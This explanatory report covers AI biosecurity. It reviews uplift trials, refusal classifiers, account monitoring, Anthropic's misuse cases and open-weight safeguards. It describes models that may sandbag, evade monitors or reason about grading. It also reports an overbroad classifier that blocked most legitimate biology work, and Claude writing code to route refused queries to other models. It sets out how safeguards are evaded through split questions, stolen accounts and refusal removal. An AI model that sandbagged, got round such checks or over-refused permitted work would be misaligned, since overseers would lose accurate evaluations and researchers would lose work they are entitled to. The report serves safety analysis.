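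For the largest planning trial, Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Some had an unreleased model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the grading scale in both groups that used the model.

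Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical plans improved in some operational respects after revision, while biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. But the standard is strict, and the biology comparison used 49 plans written with the model and 90 written without it, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

The radiological result is surprising because access to material is usually the main obstacle to such a weapon, but participants only had to describe how they would get it. Amazon then added filters and trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the uplift. No result exceeded the threshold when the test was repeated.

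### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can turn knowledge from a chatbot into laboratory skill. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked independently on the main steps of producing a harmless virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

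Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

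The partial results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps, there were 21 that people with models were more likely to reach. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold benefit for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest a modest benefit in mid-2025 and make a fivefold one very unlikely.

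Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold benefit on computer tasks with many of the same models, so working in a laboratory seems to make a large difference. In Hong and colleagues' study, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences or materials, and the researchers suggest that novices may know too little to spot such errors. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Heavy users of the models did no better than light users, and 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

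Hong and colleagues did not study how people would obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. But their participants could not study at home, and the models they used are now more than a year old. The trial is good evidence about novices in 2025 but does not show that today's models are safe. A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also recruited people with no laboratory experience but had too few participants to settle the question.

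### Why developers acted without proof

Trials with models from 2023 and 2024 found no statistically significant help with planning biological attacks, and the models also scored below experts on question sets. A researcher who co-authored the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that these low scores had helped developers rule out danger. Developers lost that evidence in 2025, when models beat the experts, although the higher scores did not prove that the models were dangerous.

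When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, so it applied a stronger set of safeguards, then called ASL-3. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5's reasoning model in August as High, also as a precaution.

Waiting for proof would have taken too long. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR, and four leading models were released while it was running. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that starts only after a trial shows that a model is dangerous will have none ready.

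Underestimating a model's danger is also worse than overestimating it, because a developer can loosen an unnecessary safeguard but cannot undo an epidemic. Safeguards can still hinder legitimate work, and Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its restrictions made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if the results are worse than expected. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer no longer controls them.

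Anthropic had previously said only that it could not rule the danger out. In September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2.

### The newest models

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, again share one underlying model, and Anthropic again decided that it had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card. Participants used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants said they could not have finished the first within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same of the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

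These numbers suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, but they are opinions about what people could have done without it. The quality of the work was less impressive. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what score would have met that threshold. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how close the model came.

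OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical thresholds. SecureBio found the model highly capable but saw no distinct jump in biological ability, with some results better than those of earlier models and others worse. It also found a weakness in how an early version refused requests, and OpenAI fixed the weakness before release.

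Some of OpenAI's new tests measure scientific judgement. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that uses 21 experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis, and it cannot have read the answer because the results are unpublished. Another test, which uses harmless organisms, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete by itself. Both tests are exploratory, but they measure something closer to the abilities behind the Critical threshold than more virology questions would.

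In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind judged that the model, now a year old, gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but generally not in enough detail to significantly help people with low to medium resources. It concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. That conclusion cannot be applied to Gemini 4, which is considerably more capable.

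### From test scores to real danger

Even an accurate measure of uplift would not give the probability of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only an informed guess, and the same study gives a reason for caution. Before learning the trial's results, experts and practised forecasters expected 27% of people with models to complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of people without them.

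Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model could deliberately score low, which researchers call sandbagging, and its developer would then underestimate the danger. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found no sandbagging. But it also found the model unusually good at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks without detection, which makes the first finding less reassuring. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasons about how it will be graded. Question sets are probably the easiest tests for a model to recognise, because they look like exams.

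Developers test much less for help with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Anthropic's September card describes automated tests for biology only and covers chemistry through tests run by people. Anthropic has reasons for putting biology first, but the Amazon trial suggests that the imbalance has gone too far. Specialists judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 69% of the chemical plans written with its help, compared with 19% of the biological ones, although the chemical plans did not meet the standard for material uplift.

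The threat models also largely leave out governments. A state weapons programme already has scientists, laboratories and money, so the danger is that a model would save it time or suggest something new. Tests for the higher thresholds cover part of this danger. But only novices took part in the laboratory trials, and METR's author expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run.

Evidence from real users has begun to fill some of the gaps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that in September 2026 Anthropic documented, for the first time, cases of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons. Google reported a user who had tried to create a guide to making a biological weapon. Such cases show that some people ask for this kind of help, which no laboratory trial can establish, but not whether the help would have worked. Companies can also count only the attempts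 they notice.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions, and Gupta and colleagues do not name the model they tested. They also cite a 2025 review of developers' reports, which found that none fully met a standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Developers have good reason to withhold the questions and the model's answers, because these could help an attacker, but much less reason to withhold the number of participants, the results of the comparison group, or the score that would have changed their decision.

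## How refusals, classifiers and account checks block misuse

Trained refusals, classifiers and account checks work best against novices asking about known weapons. They are much weaker against trained scientists whose projects are ambiguous, as five cases Anthropic published in September 2026 show.

### One request through the layers

Suppose someone who claims to develop vaccines asks a chatbot why a dangerous virus has stopped growing in their cell cultures. Both a vaccine laboratory and someone making a weapon might need the answer.

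The model's training is the first barrier. The developer gives the model many requests, some dangerous and some that only sound alarming, and rewards it for declining the dangerous ones and answering the rest. This makes the model very likely to refuse dangerous requests but doesn't guarantee it. The model can judge a request using the whole conversation, but it can't check where the user works. Refusals learned in ordinary chat can also weaken in other settings. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 easier to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface, according to the defence news outlet SOFX. In some of those tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

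Classifiers are separate from the model, so a user who gets around the model's refusals still has to get past them. One classifier can check the question, and another can check the answer as the model produces it, which helps when an innocent question leads to a dangerous reply. Anthropic trains its biology classifier from a "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and what to allow. When the classifier flags a question to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology. Fable 5's classifier covers virology, so the person with the failing virus would get Opus 5's answer.

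The classifier examines what someone asks, but not who is asking or why, and it can miss a project that a user has split into ordinary-looking questions. Account monitoring is meant to catch these cases. Software and investigators review many of a customer's conversations together, as well as how the customer signed up, paid and connected. They might notice that the person who asked about the failing virus has also asked about buying equipment through a third country.

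Monitoring fails when the company cannot see the conversations or does not know whose they are. Some business customers have agreements that prevent the developer from keeping a record of what they type. Several people may also share an account, or someone may log in with a stolen password. SecurityBrief, citing a Google report, says average black-market prices for access to Gemini, Claude and some AI coding tools more than doubled in 2026. Higher prices may put off casual buyers, but they also suggest that many people want to use someone else's account.

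A genuine vaccine researcher can apply for looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, which considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. Anthropic runs a similar verification programme and, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, supplies its most capable model for biology only to vetted organisations. Vetting can establish that a laboratory exists and locks its freezers, but it is much less likely to expose a dishonest employee or a secret purpose that the laboratory's own government has approved.

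If investigators conclude the user is dangerous, they close the account. Anthropic says it also tries to work out who was behind the activity, uses the case to improve its classifiers and shares what it has learned with governments "when relevant". Google says it also uses classifiers for Gemini, builds protections into the model and disables malicious accounts.

### How many researchers a classifier blocks for each attacker

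Because so few people attempt biological attacks, a classifier spends nearly all its time reading questions from people who mean no harm.

Suppose 100,000 people each ask a chatbot 20 biology questions a day, two million in total, and one of those people is planning an attack. The company could set its classifier in several ways:

| Setting | Attacker's questions that get through | Legitimate questions blocked | Researchers blocked at least once |
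|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: blocks 99% of dangerous questions and 20% of legitimate ones | 0 or 1 of 20 | 400,000 | 98,800 |
| Medium: blocks 90% and 1% | 2 of 20 | 20,000 | 18,200 |
| Narrow: blocks 70% and 0.05% | 6 of 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These numbers are invented, and the real share of attackers is probably far smaller. At the medium setting, a researcher has a 99% chance of getting an answer to each question, but only an 82% chance (0.99^20) of getting through a day of 20 questions without a block. The company therefore blocks the other 18%, about 18,200 researchers, for the one attacker it catches.

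Account monitoring can greatly improve on this, because the attacker would have about 18 questions blocked in a day, while a typical researcher would have one blocked every five days. If the company investigated only accounts with at least three blocks in a day, it would almost certainly find the attacker, along with about 100 researchers. This would reduce the number of accounts to read from 18,201, which is too many for investigators, to a manageable 101.

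False alarms are not spread evenly across users, though that calculation assumes they are. A virologist who works on a dangerous pathogen may trigger the classifier all day, while a student revising for a biology exam may never trigger it. Many of the accounts under investigation would therefore belong to people doing valuable work on the most dangerous diseases. Vetting these people in advance makes more sense than investigating them every week.

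### Measured performance

The best-known published results are in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested a version of Claude with 10,000 machine-generated attempts to get past its safeguards. Adding classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth as much computing as the company's baseline classifier.

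Cost no longer seems a good reason for a developer to go without these systems. The refusal figures are less informative, because most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with biology. A company could refuse one request in 2,000 overall and still refuse a large share of virologists' requests.

Fable 5 shows how large that burden can be. Anthropic had focused Claude Opus 4's safeguards narrowly on certain weapons-related tasks, but it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with nearly all biology questions blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, Anthropic announced that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most, since the classifier still blocked professional work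 in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said the new version would still generally block harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gave no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

Government testers provide a more independent check. By late 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had examined, but doing so had become harder. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the older model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the newer model's. Safeguards that take experts seven hours to defeat would stop many novices but would barely delay a state laboratory.

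### The first documented cases

All five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved working scientists, and none involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

The classifiers worked best on research meant to make viruses more dangerous. In May 2026 they blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The work could help with vaccines, but the application placed it at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigation led to the covert-access platform, which served dozens of life scientists, and Anthropic banned the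 platform that month.

A researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's more capable models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the models had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design. That is plausible for such weak models, but Anthropic was assessing its own products.

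The classifiers let through a request about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. A customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The project was to identify viral genes that disable part of the immune system, and to confirm that deleting one of them makes the virus less harmful to mice. Someone could also use that finding to make a virus more harmful, by keeping or strengthening the gene.

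The remaining two cases concerned toxins, and the classifiers hardly interfered. One researcher, whose stated goal was to develop painkillers, used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and software for optimising them. The catalogue also included molecules that act on the targets of paralysing toxins. Another redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic says the classifiers worked as designed, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and neither project fitted that description.

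Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same week, describes Google's only case, the user who tried to create a guide to making a biological weapon. This case is closer to what the classifiers were built for, because the subject is clear from the request itself. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that a user is probably not very sophisticated.

### How Anthropic judged intent

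Nobody in Anthropic's biology cases announced a plan to hurt people, so investigators relied on circumstantial evidence. Paxton, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, divides this evidence into technical facts, such as whether the work involved a potential pandemic pathogen, and social facts, such as the user's country, the institution's credibility and attempts to hide an identity or location.

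A military institute's involvement in making a virus spread more easily is a good reason to investigate, as is an instruction to keep a toxin's identity vague. Hiding one's location is a much weaker reason, because Anthropic does not serve the regions where these scientists worked. A scientist there who wanted to use Claude for any purpose, including cancer research, would have had to get around the restriction.

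Anthropic banned all the users without needing to prove hostile intent. In both toxin cases, it closed the accounts because the users had broken its rules on supported regions. A scientist doing the same work in a supported region might have kept their account.

*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, quotes an outside reviewer, the former Pentagon official Andrew Weber, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. His description goes well beyond the evidence in the report. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya project: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

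Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This supports Klein's caution and means a ban on every such institution would mostly stop harmless work.

The company concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users, because a classifier can't determine intent in highly technical research. Weber also wants to limit access to trusted researchers. They are probably right that classifiers aren't enough, but vetting has a similar weakness. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls "a credible institutional context". Credential checks would be better at excluding impostors than at excluding a state programme housed in a respected institute. They would also leave a private company to decide which of the world's biologists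 may use the best tools.

### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic had earlier chosen to launch Fable 5 with an excessively broad classifier rather than delay the model by weeks or months to wait for a better one.

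Delaying release is safer when a company doubts its filters, and it spares legitimate users a filter that blocks almost everything. The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could still supply vetted organisations. It has no effect on competitors, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra 13 days before the announcement.

### After the ban

Anthropic's ban on the covert platform shows how little a single company can do to stop determined users. The operator returned under new identities, and the platform's developers then changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developers had described as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the written results.

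The operator still lost time and accounts because of the ban. Safeguards had also limited the bird flu researcher to weaker models. Such setbacks matter most to people with little money or skill, who may give up or make a mistake that exposes them. A government laboratory can pay for new accounts, use a domestic model, or run a model with public weights, to which the original developer's classifiers and account checks no longer apply.

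Companies can also copy the abilities of a competitor's model without its safeguards. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological abilities even if those answers contain little about biology. A biology classifier would be unlikely to block such exchanges.

Monitoring gives AI companies evidence that governments may lack. The toxin researcher disclosed details of a national programme while asking for help with routine reports, and the bird flu researcher's files suggested that the research group had physical samples of the virus. Anthropic shared its findings on the covert platform with government authorities and other AI companies. An intelligence service could compare such findings with procurement records or a defector's account, but the public version omits names and countries, so other governments can check very little of it.

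Even the full conversations show only what the scientists asked for, but whether their work is legal under the BWC depends on its purpose. Only a government can prosecute the people involved, and the government with jurisdiction may be funding the research.

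## What happens to safeguards when model weights are public

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's knowledge. Most developer safeguards then stop working, because they depend on the developer running the model. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones in general ability, so safeguards on closed models mostly delay dangerous help instead of preventing it.

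### What survives a download

| Safeguard | What happens after a download |
|---|---|
| Classifiers | They stop working unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
| Monitoring and account bans | They stop working, because the developer can't see who uses the model |
| Trained refusals | They remain at first, but further training can remove them |
| Gaps in the training data | They remain and are harder to undo, but users can supply the missing material |
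| Licence terms | They still apply in law, but the developer rarely learns of a breach |

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can add its own filters and keep records. A user who wants to avoid these can choose another host or run the model privately.

A model's refusals are part of its weights, so downloaded copies have them too. However, refusal training is often easy to reverse, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One skilled person can remove the refusals and publish the altered model for everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that customising a model with ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken its refusals. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai (formerly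 Zhipu AI), a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models.

The largest models need expensive computers and expert staff, so Tse and colleagues expect most of the risk from them to come from well-resourced groups. But this barrier is temporary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware catch up with frontier models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

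Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone in June 2026, but the developer of an open-weight model can delete the files only from its own website, not from other people's computers. It can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index of AI ability. The leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

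The lag in cyber abilities seems to be longer. Epoch AI estimated in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, though this was before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Estimates for biology are much rougher. The safety organisation SaferAI found Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. These results don't give a precise lag, but they give no reason to think biology is much safer than other fields.

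Public test scores may make open-weight models look better than they are. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it had kept private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as on par with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

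### How much time a closed-model safeguard buys

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company releases the first model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. The model is closed and its safeguards work perfectly. The lag then determines when people can get the same help without safeguards:

| Assumed lag | Basis | Open-weight model catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, general ability | 6 March 2027 |
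| 4 months | Epoch AI's average for early 2026, general ability | 1 May 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, cyber | July 2027 |

The safeguards alone would therefore delay access to such a model by two to seven months. If access added one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack, the delay would avoid a total of 0.2 to 0.6 points of risk. After that, the yearly risk would be the same as if the closed model had never had safeguards. The one-point figure is invented, but the reduction would be temporary whatever the figure.

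The delay could be longer in practice. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the gap between release dates, the time a malicious user needs to switch models, and the time needed to mount an attack or deploy a defence. Someone who switches to an open-weight model still has months of laboratory work ahead. The delay helps most if governments use it to finish lasting protections, such as better screening of DNA orders.

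Some of these delays may already have ended. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. If open-weight models lag by two to seven months, one would have reached that level between June and November.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more serious concern. On Raschka's index, it matches Fable 5.1, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic placed at its CB-1 threshold for help with known weapons. If Kimi is as good at biology as it is in general, anyone can now download a model that can give the help Anthropic restricts. The index doesn't measure biology, so this is only a suspicion, but evaluators should test Kimi's biology capabilities soon.

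### Testing and staged release

Because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues argue that the developer should set stricter limits on dangerous abilities before release. The developer also has to test what the model could do without its refusals, since someone may soon remove them.

In 2025, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. Other open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot, performed about as well. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the release could still add to the biological abilities available to everyone, but judged the addition small enough to go ahead.

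Comparing a new model with those already public makes sense for a single release, but if every developer does it, each can publish a slightly more dangerous model than the last without any release looking like a large step. The EU's code of practice has a similar weakness. It exempts a developer from securing a model against theft if a more capable model is already available for download, so one careless release can lower the security required of other developers.

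Some Chinese developers now delay releasing model weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That delay was for cyber risks, but a developer could do the same for biological risks. A delay helps only if the developer is willing to cancel the release when the evaluation results are bad.

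### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to make the weights safer. Until 2025, researchers mostly did this after the main training, by teaching the model to suppress dangerous knowledge. Several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid this suppression, probably because the knowledge was still in the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the knowledge from the data before training. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Over 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The strictest filter discarded all the rest, while another used a classifier to keep some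 harmless ones for the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers then tested the models with questions about harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the earlier methods could resist.

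This is the best published evidence that a safeguard can keep working after a model's weights are downloaded, but it comes from small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are far larger and reason much better, so they might work out some of what a filter removed. The tests also measured factual knowledge, whereas recent models seem to help most with troubleshooting. A rich company or a government could afford much more retraining than O'Brien and colleagues tried.

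Filtering also can't stop a model from using information a user supplies. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A second technique, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous subjects. It reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model. That is true of a simple fact, but a novice with the paper may still need help to understand why an experiment failed.

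The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about dangerous biology. This didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores.

### Specialised biological models

Filtering seems to work less well for models trained on DNA or protein sequences. Evo 2's training data exclude viruses that infect humans, but related organisms share much of their biology, so a model can learn some of the same patterns from what remains. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) describes tests in which further training restored some of the abilities that filtering was meant to remove.

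Until recently, altering such a model required skills in both programming and biology. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that general-purpose AI agents can now help with this. A safeguard on a biological model may therefore depend partly on whether these agents refuse to help remove it.

Some companies keep the weights of their biological design tools private and offer the tools through a website, so they can screen users, as chatbot companies do. But NTI (2026) notes that restricted access makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the tools can do.

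### What developers publish and what evaluators find

OpenAI's gpt-oss tests are unusually informative for an open-weight release. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several major developers said in 2025 that they filtered harmful material from training data, but none explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes powerful models, has a framework with Concordia AI that adopts "red lines" for biological threats from an earlier framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab. Z.ai's framework is a serious statement of method, but according to CAISI, the company reported no safeguard test results for GLM-5.2, so the framework is not yet evidence of what Z.ai does before a release.

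Mistral, Europe's best-known open-weight developer, signed the EU's code of practice, so it must send the AI Office reports on its most capable models. The code does not require it to publish these reports in full, so the regulator may know much more than the public.

Government evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. The model answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but it answered many more than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It used only prompts and left the model's refusals in place, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

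Other tests found the same pattern. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a larger test of 52 models from ten developers, using prompts written by biologists. The most cautious closed model refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly all the models answered nearly all the harmless questions, so developers of open-weight models could probably add refusals without making the models much less useful.

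Better refusals in an open-weight model would stop only people who don't bother to remove them. The quality of the model's answers matters more, and CAISI's biology test did not measure it.

Governments also tend to test these models after release, when the results can no longer stop it. In Just Security, a former State Department official calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months. A joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026 took only days to appear. CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the assessment.

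### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It lets a developer copy the stronger model's abilities cheaply, including dangerous biological ones, and so shortens the lag behind stronger models. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models to build competitors.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

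It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but they did not prove it. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* instead attributes the Kimi K3 model to Moonshot's skill at scaling up known methods, including better data and algorithms. If distillation is the main cause of China's progress, account checks on closed models could also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones, but if it is a minor cause, stopping it would delay that spread only slightly.

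### The case for openness

Open weights have large benefits. Tse and colleagues list local control of sensitive data, support for neglected languages, and access for developing countries that would otherwise depend on a few foreign companies. A hospital with a poor internet connection could run a model on its own computers. Scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve can use an open-weight model without deceiving anyone.

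Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model more closely. CAISI could check Z.ai's claims because it had the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study the effects of filtering. An open-weight model can also be defenders' only option. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, reported that commercial models refused to help it analyse evidence from a live cyberattack, so it used its own copy of GLM-5.2.

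Most of these benefits don't require a model that can troubleshoot work on dangerous viruses. A filtered model could still translate medical advice or help a small company write software. The case for openness is therefore strong for AI in general but much weaker for the most dangerous biological capabilities.

Research on those viruses is the exception. A vaccine laboratory in a poor country may need the knowledge that a filter removes, and may not qualify for an American company's vetted programme. Closed models can serve such a laboratory only if companies will vet it at reasonable cost and its government trusts them not to cut off access. Otherwise, restricting open weights would shift some of the burden of safety onto countries that have little say in the decision.

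The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Tse and colleagues cite, says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. That is plausible for most models, but less so for a model that could help many novices make a contagious pathogen, because the harm could be enormous and the developer could not withdraw the weights.

### Whether treaties do better

A treaty can apply to the publisher before a model's weights are released. Moonshot, Amazon and Mistral all have offices and staff in countries that belong to the weapons conventions, and those countries' governments could require tests or forbid a release. The conventions don't clearly oblige governments to do so, and the White House's voluntary framework for testing models reportedly excludes open ones.

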